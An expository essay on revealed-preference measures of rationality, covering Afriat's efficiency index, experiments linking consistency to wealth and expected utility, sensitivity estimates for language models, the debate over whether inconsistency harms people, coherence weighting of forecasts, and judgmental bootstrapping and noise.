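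For the shopper with the apples and pears, e = 0.9 cuts each $5 budget to $4.50. She could still have bought the other bundle for $4 with money left over, so the conflict remains. At e = 0.8 each budget is $4, the price of the other bundle. Her choices then fit someone who likes the two bundles equally, so the conflict disappears and her index is 0.8.

The missing 0.2 is the fifth of one day's money that she wasted, though nobody can tell which day's. If she likes the apple bundle at least as much as the pear bundle, then on Monday she spent $5 when she could have done as well for $4. If she prefers the pear bundle, she made the same mistake on Tuesday.

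Federico Echenique argues in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) that the index is hard to interpret, and shows that a person with less stable preferences can score higher than someone with more stable ones. Ranking people by the index might mislead because it depends only on each person's worst conflict. A shopper who makes one bad mistake in 25 choices might score 0.8, while someone whose worst conflict wastes 5% of their budget scores 0.95, even if they have many such conflicts.

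Matthew Polisson and John Quah defend the index in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024). They treat a consumer the way economists treat a factory that could have made the same output for less money, which gives a single person's score a clear meaning. This comparison does less to justify ranking people by how rational they are, the use Echenique objects to.

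The index can also miss a conflict. Suppose the shopper spends $5 on one apple and two pears on Monday, when three apples and one pear would also have cost $5. On Tuesday she buys three apples and one pear for $7, when Monday's bundle would have cost $4. She has broken GARP, but any cut to Monday's budget, however small, removes the conflict, so her index is still 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out this flaw and shows that a suitable way of setting the questions avoids it with probability one.

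A high score also means little if the shopper could not have broken GARP at the prices she faced. If her income changes while prices stay fixed, and she always spends all of it, she satisfies GARP whatever she buys. Experimenters therefore vary relative prices widely and ask for many choices.

### Consistency and household wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues used the index to test whether consistent people do better outside the laboratory in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They recruited 1,182 adults from the CentERpanel, an online survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to split money between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account, with each equally likely to be chosen.

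In one round, for example, a person might be able to have 80 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or any mixture on the straight line between. A bold person could reasonably put everything in the first account and get 80 points or nothing, while a cautious one could just as reasonably put about 31 points in each and be certain of getting 31. The computer drew a new line at random for every round, and at the end each person received €0.25 a point for one round.

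In the study's 2013 working paper, the average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average before the conflicts disappeared. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment, even though they faced a harder test of 50 choices. Among the Dutch participants, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than people with high incomes, and people over 65 scored 5.1 points lower than those under 35. The gap was 2.6 points between low and high education and 2.4 points between women and men. But these and the other characteristics that Choi and colleagues recorded accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

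They then compared the scores with household wealth, excluding pensions, using the score of whoever mainly handled each household's finances. Their main analysis covered 517 households. Among households with similar income, education, occupation, age and family structure, a consistency score one standard deviation higher (about 0.13 on the index) was associated with 18% more wealth. Across their analyses, the figure ranged from 15% to 19%.

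Choi and colleagues added further controls to see if something else explained the link:

- income in earlier years, for the 449 households with records
- willingness to take risks, in the experiment and in a survey
- conscientiousness, from a personality questionnaire
- how likely people thought they were to reach the age of 80

None of these changed the estimate much. Controlling for scores on a three-question test of whether people check their first intuitions reduced it somewhat, and each extra correct answer was associated with about 12% more wealth. The estimate is also not very precise. When Choi and colleagues measured wealth in euros rather than logarithms, which let them include households in debt, the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

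Choi and colleagues concluded that the index captures an ability to make good decisions across different areas of life. They reasoned that if hidden differences between households produced the link between consistency and wealth, controls related to those differences should have weakened it. That is a fair argument, but it covers only hidden differences that resemble the controls. Parents who taught their children arithmetic and also left them a house would have raised both consistency and wealth. Wealth might also improve consistency, since people with savings get more practice at dividing money between investments. The study did not vary consistency at random, so the association it found does not prove that consistency increases wealth.

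Even proof that consistency increases wealth would concern only one objective. Someone who consistently prefers free time to income, or gives most of their income away, will end up with less wealth but may have made no mistake.

### A perfect score for a poor choice

Suppose someone in the Dutch experiment puts every point into account 1 in every round. Her index is 1 because her choices fit a utility function that counts only the points in account 1. Yet in many rounds she could get more points by choosing account 2. If the line runs from 50 points in account 1 to 100 in account 2, she gets an even chance of 50 points when she could have had an even chance of 100.

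One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for any amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and for some amounts a better chance. Anyone who wants more money should prefer the dominant gamble, however they feel about risk. Choi and colleagues regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions, and they use dominance as an additional test.

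To run it, they add a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts' prices and amounts swapped. The accounts are equally likely to pay, so a person who cares only about money and its chances should be willing to make the mirrored choices too. The examiner then computes the index for all 50 choices together. In the round just described, the mirror image has her putting 50 points into account 2 when account 1 offered 100. For half the money she spent, she could have bought 50 points in the other account, and the same holds in the mirrored round. The two choices conflict, and her index falls from 1 to 0.5. (The shopper's Monday and Tuesday purchases are also mirror images. If apples and pears were equally likely accounts, Monday's purchase alone would be enough to bring her down to 0.8.)

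Only 29 of the 1,182 participants almost always chose the same account. But many others sometimes put more points in the more expensive account, and including the mirror images lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733. Surprisingly, Choi and colleagues did not find that this stricter score helped predict wealth beyond what the original score did, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule it out.

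The mirror test catches more mistakes because the examiner knows more about the objective, namely that the two accounts are interchangeable. If account 1 paid the participant's daughter and account 2 paid a stranger, always choosing account 1 could be sensible, and the mirrored choices would not be evidence of a mistake.

### How closely people follow expected utility

GARP and dominance leave out the independence axiom, which people break in Allais's lottery choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, measured how much it matters compared with the other requirements. At Berkeley and UCLA, 168 students each made 50 choices among three accounts with equal chances of paying. Dembo and colleagues gave every student three scores on the scale of Afriat's index, each for a stricter requirement than the one before. Their 2025 working paper reports these results:

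| The choices must fit | Students with a perfect score | Students above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| One that also respects dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| Expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect score was present before independence was required. The average score was 0.875 for dominance and 0.852 for expected utility, so adding independence lowered the average by only about 0.02. For 85.1% of the students, the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the gap between the dominance score and the expected-utility score.

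To check whether the students' other mistakes were hiding their failures of independence, Dembo and colleagues drew many random halves of each student's choices and compared the two gaps again. Even among the 58 students who averaged above 0.95 for dominance, the dominance gap was significantly larger than the other for 38.

The third account also made the test for expected utility harder to pass by chance. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but always respected dominance. With two accounts, more than 80% of these simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility, so passing the test would have meant little. With three accounts, just over 20% scored above 0.9.

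A third account also lets researchers separate cycles from simple reversals. With two goods, any chain of conflicting choices contains a pair that conflict directly. With three, someone could have a cycle like that of the academic with the contracts without any two of her choices conflicting directly. Dembo and colleagues found that every student who broke GARP also contradicted herself on at least one pair, which a theory that permits cycles but still ranks every pair cannot explain.

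Since Allais, economists have built many theories that relax independence and keep the other axioms. In this experiment, such theories could explain only a little more than expected utility does. The students were dividing money between accounts rather than choosing between Allais's own lotteries, so the result doesn't show that his pattern is rare. But a low score for conformity to expected utility is weak evidence that a person has some coherent alternative in mind, because most of what lowered the scores here would count as a mistake under nearly every theory in the field.

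### Steadier choices that are no better

People often become more consistent with practice. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested whether people's choices also improve. They measured consistency by whether a person made the same choice when shown the same pair of gambles again.

In the main experiment, 155 people chose between pairs of gambles with prizes from −£1 to £5, and saw every pair four times. They saw no results until the end, when the computer played one of their choices for real money. Between one showing of a pair and another, they made the same choice 80.7% of the time on average, and they grew more consistent as the experiment went on.

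But participants became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value (average payout). The rate fell by about 1.7 percentage points with each repetition, and the trend was downward for 87.7% of participants. A cautious person can reasonably accept a lower average payout for more safety, so Spicer and colleagues also fitted a utility function to each person's choices. They found no reliable change in how often people chose the gamble with the higher expected utility.

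The participants were instead moving towards a simple rule of taking the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst prize. A second experiment had only 28 people but showed them a different set of gambles twelve times over three days. Their choices again became more consistent, but their agreement with expected value and expected utility did not reliably change. This time they moved towards taking the gamble whose worst prize was less bad.

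Some psychologists believe that people have stable preferences obscured by errors, and that practice removes the errors. On that view, the participants may have been discovering how much they disliked bad outcomes. Or they may have tired of weighing every prize and started looking at only one. Both explanations predict more consistent choices, so we can't tell from consistency which is right. Choi and colleagues warn of the same problem with GARP, since people may pass it by using a simple rule to cope with a complicated task, and the ranking their choices reveal may not be their real one.

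### Helzner's sensitivity parameter

The experiments in Warwick treated conformity to expected utility as a matter of how often a person picks the better option. But picking the worse of two nearly equal options is a smaller lapse than picking the worse of two very unequal ones. Helzner, who set language models the task of choosing insurance claims to investigate, uses a formula that takes the size of the difference into account. If option r has expected utility V(r), the probability of choosing it is

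P(r) = exp(α V(r)) / Σ exp(α V(j))

where the sum runs over all the available options j. Statisticians call this the softmax rule. The number α, which is zero or more, measures sensitivity to expected utility. Suppose two claims have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. If α is 0, the adjuster chooses between them at random. If α is 20, she picks the better one 88% of the time, and if α is 70, more than 99.9% of the time.

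Helzner aims to separate how reliably someone follows her own ranking of the options from the beliefs and values that produce the ranking. Isaac Levi made a similar distinction between committing to a standard and meeting it. For example, most people accept the rules of arithmetic but still make mistakes in sums. The two travellers with opposite preferences could have the same α, because they might follow their own rankings equally well.

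Choices reveal much less about the beliefs and values themselves. In the insurance task, none, one or both of two investigators would agree that a claim deserved a closer look. Utility runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement. Suppose one adjuster is certain that exactly one investigator will agree, and gives that outcome a utility of 0.5. Another sees a 5/8 chance that one will agree and a 3/8 chance that neither will, and gives one agreement a utility of 0.8. The claim has an expected utility of 0.5 for both adjusters, and the formula uses only that number, so they would make the same choices.

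In principle, gambles with stated probabilities solve part of this problem, because an examiner who knows the probabilities can work out the utilities. But in Helzner's simulations, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with such gambles reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. Estimates of α were much better, and going from 25 to 50 ordinary choices cut their error by 27%.

Helzner then estimated α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, on the insurance claims and on bets about coloured balls in urns, some with unknown mixtures. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five settings of its "temperature", which controls how random its output is. GPT-4o's α fell on both tasks as the temperature rose. On the urn bets, it fell from about 110 at the lowest setting to 52 at the highest. For two bets whose expected utilities differ by 0.02, that drop lowers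 the chance of choosing the better one from 90% to 74%.

Claude showed no clear trend on either task. Its sensitivity may still have changed, because Helzner calculated that even a fall as steep as GPT-4o's would probably have gone undetected on the insurance task. The results don't show that either model is more rational, nor does Helzner claim this. The models also wrote an assessment of each claim or bet before choosing, so a change in α could come from how they wrote the assessments as well as how they chose.

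Like Weiss and Shanteau's index for experts, α can be high for an adjuster who reliably picks out the most honest claimants. Helzner's statistical model allows almost any pattern of beliefs about the 30 claims, so it could represent her as believing that investigators would agree with her.

Other researchers have applied revealed-preference tests to language models more directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models behaved like textbook rational agents when choosing among investments. It treats whether models ignore details that make no economic difference as a separate question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that such results change with the model, its version and the wording of the prompt. It also notes that Afriat's theory assumes a single agent facing explicit prices, which may not describe a chatbot.

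*Revealed Rationality* proposes using the efficiency index in training as well as testing, by penalising a model in proportion to how far its index falls below 1. The penalty would push the model towards choices that fit some utility function, without favouring any particular one.

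## Whether inconsistency does people harm

Money pumps show how inconsistent people could lose money, but not whether they do. The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched the literature for studies in which breaking a rule of consistency had harmed people, and found very few.

### The search for victims

Their search found 107 articles that mentioned transitivity together with money pumps or "Dutch books", which are sets of bets that are certain to lose. None showed anyone continually exploiting a person with cyclic preferences.

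They also found 200 publications about whether a third option changes people's choice between two others. None showed that this inconsistency harmed people. Hundreds of other studies they found were about framing, in which people respond differently to the same information when it is worded differently. Of these, a few negotiation experiments came closest to showing harm, because some participants were business students whose grades could depend on how many deals they made.

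In October 2011, one of the three psychologists asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They suggested ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, participants bet as though two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all, but the bets were hypothetical.

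Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have looked for it, found none and failed to publish. The search terms were also poorly suited to finding ordinary waste, such as a hospital paying far more to save a life in one ward than in another. Choi and colleagues' study linking consistency to household wealth came out in 2014, after the researchers had replied.

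### Preference reversals

A preference reversal occurs when someone chooses one option over another but puts a higher price on the one she turned down. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced reversals with these two bets:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The two bets have almost the same average payout, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people preferred to play the safer one but put a higher price on the other.

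Arkes and colleagues explain how a dealer could profit from someone's inconsistent preferences. Suppose a woman with $2 prefers lottery A, which she would probably win, to lottery B, which has a bigger prize. But she prices A at $3 and B at $5, and will trade at those prices. The dealer sells her B for $5, which leaves her $3 in debt. He then offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts because she prefers A. Finally, he buys A from her for $3. She now has no ticket, and the dealer has her $2. Economists call this arbitrage.

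The search for preference reversals produced 1,036 articles, but only four reported testing whether reversals cost people anything. In these experiments, researchers used arbitrage against the participants:

- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) began with a reversal rate of 33%. It halved after three rounds and was below 5% after the ninth.
- Chu and Chu (1990) saw reversals fall from 55 to 1 after three trades, in a group with no limit on the number of trades.
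- Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that all but 2 of their 54 participants had stopped reversing after three rounds.
- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found no fall in the number of reversals, which was already low, but the average loss from each one fell by 39%.

Arkes and colleagues conclude that people soon learn to avoid or reduce reversals, but the same experiments are good evidence that reversals can be costly. The participants probably changed their behaviour because they were losing money. They also had unusually good conditions for learning because, unlike someone selling a house or choosing a cancer treatment, they faced similar choices repeatedly and saw their losses at once.

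The evidence is mixed on whether people learn to avoid reversals without arbitrage. Cox and Grether (1996) found that reversals became much rarer over five rounds of an auction, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2010) found no decline over six rounds with real money.

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) gave more than 800 people 72 problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and consistency over time earned more on average, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk, household income and success at school. As with household wealth, though, higher earnings mean better decisions only for people who wanted to earn as much as possible.

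### Useful rules that produce inconsistent choices

Arkes and colleagues also argue that a good decision method can lead to inconsistent choices. One of their examples is a model by the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal uses one unit of energy in each period, can store up to 40 units, and starves if it runs out. It can feed in places that differ in the chance of finding food and the chance of meeting a predator. When it has between 15 and 38 units stored, it does best to choose place B over A, C over B, and A over C.

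If the animal's future were the same whichever two places it was choosing between, each place would give it a fixed probability of survival, and choosing the higher probability could never produce a cycle. So its future must depend on the pair, presumably because the same two places will be its only choices later. Feeding at A when the alternative is B is then a different option from feeding at A when the alternative is C. As with Sen's dinner guest, the choices look irrational only to an observer who doesn't know the goal.

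People seem to be less consistent than other animals. The philosopher David Thorstad remarks in *Accuracy and Coherence* that people contradict themselves all the time, while an inconsistent rat is a noteworthy scientific finding. If being rational meant being consistent, the most intelligent species would be the least rational. Thorstad offers an explanation in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024). People have limited time and attention, and the methods that give them the most accurate judgments or the best decisions are often not the most consistent.

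Suppose a car buyer cares most about price and then about safety. She could always buy the cheaper car and consider safety only when two prices are equal. Her choices would never form a cycle, but she would accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar. It would be more sensible to ignore price differences below $1,000 and choose the safer car in those cases. Thorstad applies this rule to three cars:

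| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating (stars) | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A costs only $400 more than B, so she chooses A, which is safer. B costs $800 more than C, so she chooses B over C. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so she chooses C over A. Her choices now form a cycle, even though she is using a better rule.

She could avoid the cycle by putting a price on safety. At $500 a star, A's three extra stars are worth more than the $1,200 they cost, and her full ranking is A, then C, then B. Doing this is easy with three cars and two features. Thorstad answers suggestions like this by saying that people often can't consider everything relevant to a decision, which is plausible for someone comparing a hundred cars on twenty features. But the trade-off then comes from a shortage of time, and a hospital with a spreadsheet and a finance department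 may not face it.

Thorstad also describes a shopper who carefully compares two cereals and then keeps buying the better one out of habit. Its maker gradually shrinks the box and raises the price. When the shopper compares the cereals again, he switches brands, though neither cereal has changed since the week before. His choices in those two weeks conflict. He could have avoided this by never reconsidering, but then he would have kept buying what had become the worse cereal. Thorstad's examples show how the trade-off can arise, but not how common it is.

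### Too many beliefs to check

Even people who want to be fully consistent can't check all their beliefs. Arkes and colleagues imagine someone who knows 150 people and has 20 beliefs about each of them, which makes 3,000 beliefs. The number of pairs among n beliefs is

n(n − 1)/2

or 4,498,500 in this case. Arkes and colleagues say that checking one pair a second for eight hours a day would take more than six years, but this is a mistake, as it would take about 156 days.

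They are still right that full consistency is out of reach, because checking pairs is not enough. "The shop opens every weekday", "today is Tuesday" and "the shop is shut all day today" cannot all be true, though any two of them can. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have about 4.5 billion sets of three to check, which would take more than 400 years at the same speed. If we count sets of every size, each new belief doubles the total.

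Gigerenzer (2019) makes a similar point about completeness in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*. In 1992 there were 10 websites, so anyone could check whether they had a preference between every pair by making 45 comparisons. By 2016 there were more than a billion websites, and the same check would have taken about a billion billion comparisons.

This is a good reason not to demand perfect consistency from anybody, but it doesn't excuse inconsistencies that are easy to find. A hospital administrator can compare the cost of saving a life across a few dozen programmes without checking the rest of his beliefs.

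### Where consistency helps

Arkes and colleagues argue that consistency is valuable in particular settings, where it serves some other goal. Males of the fish species *A. burtoni*, for instance, fight over territory. A male who has seen one rival beat a second, and the second beat a third, can infer that the first would also beat the third, which helps him avoid fights he would lose. The inference works because some fish are stronger than others. If the third fish could beat the first, as in rock, paper, scissors, the same reasoning would lead him into fights he would lose.

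Their other example is DNA evidence. Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2003) gave realistic rape case files to 27 legal professionals and 127 law students. Some files expressed the reliability of the DNA match in conditional probabilities, and others in counts, such as how many of every 100,000 people who were not the source would match anyway.

| | Conditional probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|
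| Professionals who correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source | 13% | 68% |
| Students who did so | 1% | 44% |
| Professionals who voted guilty | 45% | 32% |
| Students who voted guilty | 55% | 33% |

If courts present statistical evidence sometimes as conditional probabilities and sometimes as counts, defendants facing the same evidence may get different verdicts. Using one format everywhere would treat them more equally. But always using conditional probabilities would be just as consistent as always using counts, and most lawyers would misunderstand the evidence.

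### Economists' beliefs about prostate cancer

Inconsistency could also do harm if it tends to accompany false beliefs. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tested whether people with consistent beliefs are better informed. Their interviewer questioned 133 men, 123 of them economists, at the annual meeting of the American Economic Association about the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for prostate cancer.

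The interviewer measured accuracy by asking for an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying of it. Published estimates were 17.7% and 2.8%.

To measure consistency, he told the men that among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5% test positive and 2.5% have the cancer. He then asked how likely a man who tests positive is to have cancer, and how likely a man with cancer is to test positive. Both answers depend on the number of men who have cancer and also test positive, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for such probabilities, fixes the ratio between them:

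P(cancer | positive) / P(positive | cancer) = P(cancer) / P(positive) = 2.5/5 = 1/2

Answers of 34% and 68% have the right ratio and match the published estimates, while answers of 10% and 20% are equally consistent but far from the truth.

Inconsistency and inaccuracy were almost uncorrelated (−0.04). The lifetime estimates of the 24 men with perfectly consistent answers were typically wrong by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Consistency also did not predict who had taken the test, whereas men who said a doctor had influenced them were 27 percentage points more likely to have taken it, after allowing for other differences.

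The sample was large enough to detect a moderate correlation, but Berg and colleagues could have missed a weak one. The two sets of questions also tested different abilities. An economist can work out that one probability must be half the other without knowing anything about cancer. The survey is therefore good evidence that being able to apply Bayes' rule doesn't make people well informed about medicine. It is weaker evidence about whether consistent answers to several questions on one subject are a sign that someone knows it.

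### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Researchers who combine many people's estimates have found that coherence can be a sign of accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). In their experiments, 58 students judged the probability of related statements on 60 topics. For example, they judged how likely it was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was.

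Suppose a student gives these three statements probabilities of 80%, 40% and 90%. The first two should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 30 points. The nearest coherent answers are 70%, 30% and 100%. The student's incoherence, ι, is the distance between the two sets of answers:

ι = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17

The researchers then average everyone's adjusted answers, giving less weight to people with a higher ι. One formula for the weight is exp(−βι), where a larger β penalises incoherence more heavily. If β is 10, this student's answers get about 0.18 times the weight of a perfectly coherent student's.

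Karvetski and colleagues improved on a simple average by up to 30% by both adjusting and weighting the answers. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the students' answers and found that weighting alone cut the average error by up to 21.4%. They also analysed experiments in which 2,858 people used statistics about an imaginary island to work out probabilities about its turtles. Weighting cut the error in those experiments by up to 38.0%.

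These were the best results from many combinations of group size and formula, so a forecaster who had to choose the settings in advance might gain less. But *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* also reports a significant gain in accuracy on real forecasts, though its weights did not depend on coherence alone. It used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people.

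Collins and colleagues think weighting works on factual questions because correct answers are coherent. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 100%, 0% and 100% without thinking about consistency. As this explanation predicts, weighting helped more when the experimenters put questions on all the other topics between related ones. When related questions came together, students who didn't know the answer could still make their numbers add up, so coherence was a weaker sign that they knew the answer.

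This may also explain why Berg and colleagues found no link between consistency and accuracy. Their interviewer asked the two related questions together, and they measured accuracy on different questions. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, they found little benefit, and almost none when related questions were asked together.

Weighting by coherence can also favour the wrong people. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first on the Moon is as coherent as one who is certain it was Armstrong. In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to every question, which happened to be coherent. With the most severe weighting, larger groups sometimes did slightly worse than medium-sized ones, because they were more likely to include one of these four.

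Adjusting a person's own answers is safer. Suppose someone gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. If it rains, the sum of the squared errors is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Changing both answers to 50% reduces it to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and both sums are the same if it stays dry. Thorstad's article describes a general theorem that, under a range of plausible measures of accuracy, moving incoherent probabilities towards the nearest coherent ones brings them closer to the truth, whatever the truth is.

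In the HIV example, the person whose beliefs were nearly right but incoherent, at 99.9% and 1%, would reduce their squared error by moving to 99.45% and 0.55%. But adjusting for coherence would not help someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, because those disastrous beliefs are already coherent.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but points out that it covers only finished beliefs, not the thinking that produced them. To think more coherently, people may have to use cruder methods and lose more accuracy than they gain. With only a few related probabilities, though, they can avoid this loss by estimating them however they like, writing down the answers and then adjusting them to be consistent. They have to make the adjustment before acting on the answers, so it doesn't help the car buyer if she has already bought the car.

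### The present dispute

Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, still holds that there is strikingly little evidence that inconsistency matters. He cites the searches of more than 100 articles on transitivity and more than 1,000 on other supposed errors. But he doesn't mention that only four of the 1,036 articles on preference reversals tested whether the reversals harmed people, or that arbitrage changed people's behaviour in those experiments. He also omits the warning, which he repeated in 2019, that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that inconsistency is harmless.

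The question matters for public policy. Some governments "nudge" people by arranging their choices so that they are more likely to pick what officials think is best for them. Supporters often justify this by saying that people's irrationality harms them. Gigerenzer would rather teach people to reason better. He reports that about 80% of 1,000 gynaecologists could not work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram, but almost all of them could after an hour's teaching. This is a good argument for teaching, but it also shows that consistency can matter, because the doctors learned to reach the answer that Bayes' rule requires.

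The philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop, who coined the phrase "rationality wars" in 2002, thought the two sides disagreed mainly about how often people break the rules. Gigerenzer replies that they disagree about what good reasoning is. He thinks the rules of consistency apply at most to "small worlds", such as lotteries, in which people know every possible outcome and consequence. Outside small worlds, he would judge a way of deciding by how well it works. *Rationality wars* (Hortal, 2025) describes the dispute as a contemporary debate across economics, psychology, public policy and philosophy.

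When people can measure success, judging a method by its results is a good alternative to judging it by consistency. Gigerenzer and his colleagues can do this for weather forecasts, medical diagnoses and bank failures. But the research strategy he set out with Arkes and Hertwig begins by identifying the goal of the person or group, and nobody knows how to do that for a magistrate who cannot say how much weight to give punishment relative to reform.

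## Replacing a judge with a consistent model of that judge

An insurer that seldom learns which claims were honest cannot tell its adjusters which of their decisions were mistakes, but it can make those decisions more consistent. One way is to replace an adjuster with a formula that imitates her. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, and it has four steps:

1. List the facts, or cues, that she sees about every claim, such as the sum claimed and the age of the policy, and turn them into numbers.
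2. Ask her to rate a large number of claims for suspicion.
3. Find the formula that best predicts her ratings from the cues.
4. Use the formula to rate new claims in her place.

The formula is usually a weighted sum. With three cues x₁, x₂ and x₃, it is

rating = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Linear regression, a standard statistical method, can fit the formula without anyone knowing which claims were fraudulent. It chooses a and the three weights to minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's ratings and hers.

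### How a copy can beat the original

The formula can be more accurate than the adjuster even though it is built entirely from her own ratings. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explains why with the example of a psychologist who rates how likely callers to a suicide prevention centre are to try to kill themselves. On days when he is tired or distracted, the psychologist gives a caller a different rating from the one he would have given the day before. These fluctuations are unrelated to the caller's risk, so they can only make his ratings less accurate. A formula based on hundreds of his ratings mostly averages out the fluctuations, and it always gives two callers with the same cues the same rating.

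The formula also loses the psychologist's insights into how facts interact. He may think that a caller who owns a gun and has attempted suicide before is in far more danger than the two facts would suggest separately, and a weighted sum can't express that. The formula will do better than he does only if the fluctuations in his judgment cause more error than such insights prevent.

Goldberg compared judges with models of them on a task with known answers. Each of 861 psychiatric patients had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from the scores, then checked both the ratings and the formula's predictions against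 the diagnoses.

The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas modeling them averaged .31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they modeled, and the other four trailed by no more than about .01. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

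A gain of .03 is small, and Goldberg used an equation to show where it comes from:

formula − psychologist = m(1 − s) − c√(1 − e²)√(1 − s²)

Here m is the formula's correlation with the diagnoses, s is its correlation with the psychologist's ratings, and e is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best possible weighted sum. The remaining term, c, measures whether the psychologist's departures from the formula contain any insight. It is the correlation between what the formula misses in the ratings and what the best weighted sum misses in the diagnoses. With the averages for the 29 psychologists, the difference is roughly

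.31 × .23 − .08 × .89 × .64 ≈ .071 − .046 ≈ .03

The psychologists' departures from their formulas therefore contained some insight as well as fluctuations. Dropping the departures lost about .05 from that insight but gained about .07.

Averaging worked better than modelling. The mean of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated at .35 with the diagnoses, and fitting a formula to the mean reduced this to .33. Averaging had already cancelled out most of the fluctuations, so the formula removed little more and lost some of the psychologists' insight. An insurer with plenty of adjusters might do best to average their ratings, but every adjuster would then have to study every claim.

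Goldberg also found no relation between how closely a psychologist's ratings followed a formula and how accurate they were. Choosing the most consistent psychologist would therefore not have meant choosing a more accurate one, even though making a given psychologist more consistent usually improved their accuracy.

### Bias and noise

In 2021 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published the book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In an extract, *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare people making judgments to teams shooting at a target. A biased team's shots all land to the same side of the bullseye, while a noisy team's shots are scattered. Kahneman, in *The easiest way to understand noise is by thinking about measurements*, gives the formula that combines the two:

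mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, which measures how far they typically fall from their average. The formula holds because each judgment's error is the bias plus the difference between that judgment and the average judgment. Squaring this sum also produces a term with the product of the two parts, but that term averages to zero because the differences add up to zero.

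Suppose the right payment for a stolen bicycle is $100. If an adjuster could assess the claim many times without remembering it, she would offer $110 on average, with a standard deviation of $20. Her mean squared error is

10² + 20² = 100 + 400 = 500

A formula that always offers her average of $110 has an error of only 100. But if the formula leaves out a cue she uses, such as the bicycle's condition, and offers $125, its error is 25² = 625, and the insurer would have done better to keep the adjuster. The formula is worse than the adjuster when its bias exceeds √500, or about $22.

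If nobody knows the right payment, the insurer can still find out that the adjuster's offers vary by $20 and that the formula's offer is $15 above her average, but not whether the extra $15 is a mistake. If the right payment were $120, the formula's error would be only 25, and hers would still be 500. The formula is certain to improve on the adjuster only when its offer equals her average, because it then removes the noise without changing the bias.

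### Measuring noise without the answer

The back of a paper target shows how widely the bullet holes are scattered, but not how far they are from the bullseye. Similarly, an organisation can measure its noise without knowing the correct answer, by giving several employees the same case and comparing their answers. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit.

Two of the three carried out an audit at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43% between adjusters setting the payout for the same claim, according to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business. When the three asked 828 executives in various industries how much expert judgments would vary, the median answer was 10%.

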